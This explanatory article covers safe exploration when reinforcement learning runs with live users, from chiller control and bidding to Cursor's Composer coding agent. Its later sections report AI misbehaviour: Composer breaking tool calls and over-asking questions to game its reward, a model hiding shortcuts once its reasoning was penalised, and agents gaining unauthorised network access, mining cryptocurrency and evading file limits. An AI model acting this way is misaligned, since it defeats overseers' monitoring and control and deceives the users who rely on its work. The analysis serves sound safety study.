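The trial gives some evidence that the algorithm learned. By the end it rated prompts as useful in the evening for people who had been brushing badly, had received few prompts and had not opened the app the day before. It rated them as useless in the morning for people who were already brushing well and using the app. To check whether these patterns were luck, the researchers simulated the trial 500 times for each situation, assuming that prompts had no effect in that situation. Both patterns stood out from the simulated ones. A third pattern, for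 people who had been brushing badly and had already received a fair number of prompts, in the morning, looked just as convincing on a graph but did not stand out from the simulations.

None of this shows that the algorithm improved people's brushing or that the penalty for sending too many prompts reduced annoyance. The 2024 paper leaves the health results to a separate analysis and doesn't compare versions with and without the penalty.

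A larger trial should answer the first of these questions. *Personalized Digital Behavior Change Interventions to Optimize Oral Hygiene Behaviors*, Tundra Space's copy of the trial's registry entry, lists 230 participants, a start in January 2026 and completion in September 2027. Everyone gets the toothbrush and an app that records their brushing, but only one group gets the coaching. According to MedPath, the learner now adjusts the timing, frequency and content of the prompts, so it has far more to explore than it did in the first trial, where it made a yes-or-no choice.

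### Bidding for advertisements on Taobao

On the shopping site Taobao, software bids for ad space on behalf of advertisers. Each advertiser sets a budget, and the software tries to win as much value as possible within it. Companies usually trained bidding policies in a simulator built from past auctions because they thought training in the live market was too risky.

Mou, Huo and colleagues (2022), in *Sustainable Online Reinforcement Learning for Auto-bidding*, show how unreliable that simulator was. They ranked ten policies in the simulator and then tested them on real auctions. The policy ranked first in the simulator came ninth in the real auctions, and the one ranked third came last. The policy that did best in the real auctions had ranked seventh in the simulator. The two rankings have a correlation of about −0.5, so choosing a policy at random would have been no worse. The simulator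 left out an early stage of the auction and other advertisers' reactions.

The team therefore explored in the live market, and first had to decide what "unsafe" means there. No single bid is dangerous. An absurdly high one wastes a little money, and sensible bids for the rest of the day can make up for it. An advertiser gets hurt when the software bids too high for hours and burns the budget, or bids too low and hardly spends it. A list of forbidden bids would miss this. Mou and colleagues instead limited the total loss over a day, compared with a policy $\mu_s$ that the site already trusted:

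$$V(\mu_s) - V(\pi_e) \le \epsilon_s,$$

where $V$ is the expected value won in a day, $\pi_e$ is the exploring policy, and the researchers set $\epsilon_s$ at 5% of $V(\mu_s)$.

They turned this into a rule for single bids by proving, under some assumptions about the market, that a small change in one bid can change the day's total only so much. If $L$ is the most that the total can change per unit of bid, and the learner explores for $\Delta T$ steps in a row, then it may move each bid away from the trusted one by at most

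$$\xi = \frac{\epsilon_s}{L\,\Delta T}.$$

(The published formula also has a discount factor, which makes the range slightly wider when exploration starts late in the day.) Suppose the trusted policy yields 1,000 points of value a day, so the allowed loss is 50 points. If moving one bid by one yuan changes the total by at most 10 points, and the learner explores for 20 steps, each bid may move by up to 0.25 yuan. Exploring for 40 steps would halve that limit. For the rest of the day, the software bids exactly as the trusted policy would.

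The learner drew bids at random from the permitted range, favoring those close to the trusted bid and those its current estimates rated highly. In the live system, the range extended 0.1 on either side of the trusted bid. The preference for closeness was weak, making a bid at the edge of the range only about 20% less likely than one in the middle. The fixed range was therefore the main safeguard, and the learner's estimates mainly determined whether bids fell above or below the trusted bid.

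In a live test on 1,300 advertisers, exploration steered towards promising bids reduced the value won by 1.83%, while plain random noise around the trusted bid reduced it by 3.32%. Both losses are within the 5% allowance, and the difference suggests that steering reduces the loss from exploration. But these figures are averages, so some advertisers may have lost much more than 5%, which the rule does not prevent.

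The benefit of the exploration itself is less clear. The team collected data from 10,000 advertisers and trained a new policy after each round. Before any exploration, a policy trained only on the trusted policy's records already won 3.20% more than a freshly trained version of the existing method. After three rounds the advantage was 3.75%. Exploration can therefore account for only about half a percentage point, and even that may be chance, because in another live test, ten training runs that differed only in their random starting point ranged from 0.53% worse than the existing method to 3.01% better. Measured against the trusted policy, the reported gain shrank from 3.21% to 0.95% over the same rounds, which is hard to explain unless the policy used for comparison had also changed. Most of the benefit seems to have come from training on real records instead of the simulator.

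If the 0.55% gain is real, exploration could still be worth the money. An advertiser who loses 1.83% for a month and then gains 0.55% recovers the loss after a little over three months of gains. A site that explores with 10,000 advertisers and then gives the better policy to a million recovers it within a day or two, although the advertisers who took the losses get only a small share of the gains.

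### Which harms got limits and which got prices

| | Cooling | Oralytics | Auto-bidding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruled out completely | Settings that break any of 59 constraints | More than two prompts a day | Bids outside the range; spending over the budget |
| Limited, with some violations expected | 24 sensor readings | Nothing | Loss of value, to 5% on average |
| Priced in the reward | Energy | Too many prompts | Nothing apart from the value won |
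| Exploration | 5% of steps, among all settings that pass the checks | Every decision partly random | Random bids in a narrow range for part of the day |
| Fallback | The old rule-based controller | The last schedule, or a coin toss | The trusted policy |

All the absolute limits apply to things the software itself controls, such as a setting, a bid or a number of messages, which the operators could guarantee. For anything that depended on the weather or on other bidders, they had to accept limits on predicted or average values.

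Only Oralytics penalizes a separate harm. Annoying someone with prompts matters there mainly because the person brushes less later on, so the harm and the benefit can both be measured in seconds of brushing. On Taobao, the harm is lost value, which the reward already counts. In the cooling trials, nobody had a way to convert the discomfort of a stuffy clinic into kilowatt-hours. A designer who can't measure the harm and the benefit in the same unit should probably set a limit instead of a penalty.

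How much each system explored depended on how bad its worst permitted action was. Gazi and colleagues list harm, burden and disengagement as the restrictions on exploration with people. One extra reminder from Oralytics causes very little of any of them, so the system could randomise every decision and even fall back on a coin toss. The bidding system explored often but changed each bid only slightly. The cooling controller could make larger changes, but it explored on one step in twenty and only after two rounds of checks.

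None of the three teams used a penalty that adjusts itself during training, despite the research on the subject. In the cooling trials, such a penalty would have had little time to adjust. The controller got a new policy once a day and ran on alternate days, which allows about 45 rounds in three months, while Spoor and colleagues' simulated robots went through 1,750 updates of the penalty multiplier. The controller would also have needed a separate multiplier for each of its 24 sensor limits. The engineers adjusted the limits themselves, by looking at what the controller did and talking to the people who ran the building.

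The harms in all three cases were also mild or easy to reverse. A warm room can be cooled again, and a wasted advertising budget is a permanent but small loss. The worst accidents in a chiller plant are more serious, but the building's own safety checks protected the equipment from the learner's mistakes. These deployments are therefore good evidence about how to explore when mistakes are mild or reversible, but they offer much less guidance for a system where a single mistake could kill someone.

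## What happens when language-model agents learn from live users?

A language-model *agent* is a language model that can take actions as well as write text. Composer, the software company Cursor's coding agent, can edit files, run commands and search the web. Each of these actions is a *tool call*. Cursor trains Composer partly by releasing new versions to users and scoring them on how those users react. Most mistakes are mild because a programmer can undo a bad edit, but a command can delete files permanently.

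### Exploring by sampling

A language model writes one word or word fragment at a time and draws each from a probability distribution. The same request can therefore lead to different code, different tool calls or a question to the user. The agent explores through this variation, and training makes the responses that earned high rewards more likely.

Cursor runs several attempts at each simulated coding task and compares them, according to the Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026). A live user normally gets only one attempt per request, so a bad reaction may mean that the response was poor or that the request was impossible.

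Cursor first used live training on Tab, a simpler model that suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain explain the basic reward in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (2025). An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one loses 0.25, and showing nothing scores 0. If the user accepts with probability $p$, a suggestion earns on average

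$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25,$$

so the model should make a suggestion only when $p$ is above 25%. The designers chose that threshold first and worked out the penalty from it. The reward they actually used also depends on the size of the suggestion and on whether it leads to others.

The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Since $0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$, users accepted about as many suggestions as before and had fewer bad ones to dismiss.

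This kind of training needs fresh data. For a policy $\pi_\theta$ with adjustable parameters $\theta$, the learner estimates the direction of improvement as

$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\bigl[R(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\bigr].$$

Training makes responses with a positive reward $R$ more likely and those with a negative reward less likely. The average is over responses from the *current* policy, so once the parameters change, the old responses no longer give an unbiased estimate. Cursor therefore has to release each new version to users before it can train the next one. For Tab, releasing a version and collecting its data took 1.5 to 2 hours.

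The designer also has to turn a user's behaviour into a number. RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* describes a version of this method for Continue, an open-source coding tool. A suggestion counts as accepted if the user presses Tab, and as rejected if ten seconds pass or the user makes some other edit. If a programmer reads a long suggestion for 11 seconds before accepting it, this rule will already have counted it as rejected, which could teach the model to avoid long suggestions even when they are good.

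### A new Composer every five hours

In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described the same approach for Cursor's Composer in *Improving Composer through real-time RL*. Cursor still does much of its training in simulated coding environments, which can be very realistic because a copy of a programmer's computer is itself a computer. The user is much harder to simulate. Real requests are often vague, and the user may interrupt, change the goal or lose patience. Models that imitate users introduce errors, which Cursor avoids by learning from real users.

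Each round of live training has four steps:

1. Cursor collects billions of tokens (words and word fragments) from people's use of the current version and converts their reactions into rewards.
2. It updates the model's parameters.
3. It runs the new version on a set of tests to look for significant regressions. One of them, CursorBench, consists of tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
4. If the results are good, it releases the new version.

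A round takes about five hours, so nearly all the data come from the version that Cursor is updating. The rewards are noisy, and training needs large batches to make progress even with fresh data. Jackson and colleagues add that older data would make training more likely to push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

In an A/B test, which gives different users different versions and compares the results, the live-trained Composer 1.5 did better on three measures:

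| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| The agent's edit stays in the codebase | +2.28% |
| The user sends a dissatisfied follow-up | −3.13% |
| Waiting time | −10.3% |

The gains in edits and follow-ups are small, and the post gives neither the number of users nor a margin of error. The gains are still more direct evidence than a benchmark score, because they come from people doing their own work.

The tests before release check a version as a whole rather than each action, as a safety filter does, so a version that passes can still run a harmful command. Comparing each version only with the one before can also miss a slow decline. Thirty days of five-hour rounds produce 144 versions. If each is 0.5% less likely than the last to make an edit, few of the comparisons will look alarming, but editing will have fallen by about half. Comparing new versions with a fixed older one would reveal the drop.

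### Breaking the tool call to avoid the penalty

Jackson and colleagues report two cases in which Composer learned to avoid penalties instead of doing better work. In both, the reward penalized avoiding the task less than making an honest attempt and failing.

Cursor originally discarded any training example that contained an invalid tool call. Its model, Composer, learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because it then never received a negative reward.

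In the formula above, a discarded example adds nothing to the average, as if its reward were zero. If a success earns 1 and a failure loses 1, then opting out scores higher on average than trying whenever the chance of success is below 50%, as with the puzzle-solving models that could answer "I don't know". Broken calls can spread even if training never rewards them, because training makes honest attempts at hard tasks less likely and the alternatives, including broken calls, more likely.

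Cursor fixed this by keeping the broken calls in the data as negative examples. With the rewards above, a penalty of 0.5 for a broken call would only have lowered the break-even point to a 25% chance of success, and breaking the call would still have scored higher on tasks below that. A penalty of 1, the same as for failure, removes the advantage on every task. A much larger penalty could discourage the model from using complicated commands, where it is more likely to break a call by accident.

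### When asking beats editing

In the second case, Composer learned to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward came from the edits it made, and it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor does want Composer to ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never began to discourage asking, and without a correction the rate of editing would have fallen steeply.

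Tab's numbers can illustrate the problem, although Composer's real reward was different. An edit again scores $p - 0.25$ on average, where $p$ is now the chance that the user keeps it, and a question scores 0. The model therefore scores higher on average by asking a question whenever $p$ is below 25%, whether or not the answer would help.

For the user, the value of a question depends on what happens next. Suppose the answer changes the chance of a good edit from $p$ to $p'$, and answering takes time worth 0.1. Asking first is then better than editing at once only if

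$$p' - 0.25 - 0.1 > p - 0.25, \quad \text{or} \quad p' - p > 0.1.$$

The answer has to raise the chance of a good edit by more than ten percentage points.

| Request | Chance now | Chance after an answer | Editing at once | A question, as the reward scores it | A question and then an edit, for the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague | 40% | 90% | 0.15 | 0 | 0.55 |
| Clear but difficult | 20% | 20% | −0.05 | 0 | −0.15 |

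The reward favours the wrong action in both rows. It favours guessing at the vague request, where a question would help a lot, and asking about the clear one, where the user would be better off if the agent tried at once or admitted that it couldn't do the job.

In this example the incentive to ask does reverse, at 25%. Jackson and colleagues attribute their one-way incentive to a quirk in their reward function, which they don't describe. One possible cause is that many algorithms score each response relative to an average that moves as the model learns. Suppose a question scored the same as an average edit. If the model makes equal numbers of edits with a 90%, 70%, 50% and 30% chance of success, the average is 60%, and a question scores higher than the two riskier kinds. Once the model stops making those, the average rises to 80%, and a question also scores higher than the edits with a 70%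 chance. Three quarters of the editing would disappear, although two-thirds of the lost edits had at least a 50% chance of success.

Cursor noticed the falling rate of edits through monitoring and changed the reward function until the rate stabilised. A designer could achieve this by penalising each question, or by giving the question credit for the edit that follows it. Too large a penalty would make the agent edit when it should ask. Cursor tests for that fault separately, using questions that call for an answer and no change to the code.

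If the model asked users more questions instead of making risky edits, the share of its edits that stay in the codebase would also rise. Suppose users keep 80 of 100 edits, and the model then stops making the ten riskiest, of which users would have kept four. Users now keep 76 of 90, or 84%, even though no edit has improved. A designer therefore has to consider both the share of edits kept and the number of edits made.

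### Can users catch what the reward misses?

Jackson and colleagues call this behaviour *reward hacking*, getting a high score without doing what the designer wanted. They consider it a bigger risk in live training, because the model can exploit any flaw in how the system collects data and turns it into rewards. But they also think it is harder to get away with, because cheating in a simulator just produces a higher score, while real users complain, and their complaints work much like bug reports.

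That argument is persuasive for faults that users notice quickly. But Composer usually gets its feedback within an hour of suggesting an edit, and a security hole in accepted code can go unnoticed for months. Until someone finds it, training rewards the model for writing similar code. Broken tool calls also show that complaints aren't enough, since users could see these failures but the training data left them out. Jackson and colleagues expect feedback to become rarer but clearer as agents take on longer tasks, because people will judge a finished job instead of a single edit.

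Cursor also watches for unwanted habits in simulated training and adds rewards or penalties when they appear. The *Composer 2 Technical Report* mentions a model that began to leave long stretches of reasoning in code comments, and one that stopped using any tool except the command line. It also describes a penalty for effort that grows more slowly as a task goes on:

$$C(x) = \frac{(1+kx)^{1-q} - 1}{k(1-q)}.$$

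Here $x$ combines the amount of text, the number of tool calls and the number of turns, while $k$ and $q$ set the curve. With $k = 1$ and $q = 0.5$, the penalty is 2 points for three units of effort and 18 points for 99. If the penalty instead grew at a constant rate, with the same 2 points for three units, it would reach 66 points for 99, which could make giving up on a long task the better choice. The curved penalty still discourages wasted steps on easy tasks, where users are most likely to mind them.

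### Penalising the explanation instead of the act

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it to find out whether a model is cheating. Penalizing that text can hide the cheating without reducing it. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a Google training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning as well. Open discussion of shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

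According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the 61% refers to how often the model used terms connected with such hacks, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common over the same run. If the hacks themselves also increased by 26%, every 1,000 at the start would have become 1,260 by the end, and the number taken silently would have risen from 112 to about 459. A monitor that counted only suspicious words would have recorded a large improvement.

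The run was small and was not part of any production model's training. In a comparable run where the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning hacks at about the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the first run. It is weaker evidence that the penalty caused the extra hacking, which ordinary training might have produced anyway.

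Google cites the case as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning. Such a penalty would be especially harmful for an operator with live users, because the reasoning may be the only early sign of a fault that users can't see.

### When the test system is connected to the real one

Live training is hard to justify for an agent whose actions nobody can undo. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of practical lessons on training language models, gives a strict rule for web agents that can submit forms or delete things. Developers should train and test them only on a sandboxed copy of the site, on mock services, or in a mode that doesn't carry out the actions. On the live system, developers should limit what the agent can reach and how fast it can act, and a person should confirm anything irreversible. Composer's live training is more permissive, since some of its exploration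 happens in users' own projects, but a programmer oversees the work there.

The rule assumes that the sandbox is separate from the live system. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four incidents in which models gained unauthorised access to real systems. A misconfiguration had left the models connected to the internet, although their instructions said they were offline. All four incidents happened in evaluations, not in training. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts, including some from reinforcement learning, found no other case as severe.

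*Let It Flow* (2025), a report on building an agent model called ROME, also documents unauthorised actions during reinforcement learning training on Alibaba's cloud. In one case, an agent opened a remote-access connection from its machine to an outside address, which could have let someone bypass the protections against incoming traffic. The developers also found that processors provided for training were being used to mine cryptocurrency. They responded in part by assembling safety scenarios for the model's training, including coding tasks that tempt an agent to change protected system files as a shortcut.

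*DeepSeek Elastic Compute (DSec)* (2026), which describes the sandboxes that the AI company DeepSeek uses to train agents at scale, reports less dramatic failures. Some agents looked for existing solutions outside the sources they were supposed to use. One agent tried to get around limits that engineers had placed on file access. Others crashed their machines, in one case during a broad file search that triggered an operating system bug. In a security exercise, an agent crashed its own machine by running attack commands there instead of on the intended target.

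These failures can also disrupt other tasks on the same equipment. They make rewards less reliable, because checking the final answer can't show whether the agent solved the task or found the solution somewhere it shouldn't have looked.

Cursor's training system can manage hundreds of thousands of virtual machines in one cluster, so even very rare actions are likely to happen somewhere. Cursor therefore sends all internet traffic from these machines through a service that controls which requests are allowed and removes sensitive information from them. This service is a safety filter for the whole sandbox and can block connections that no designer thought to penalise.
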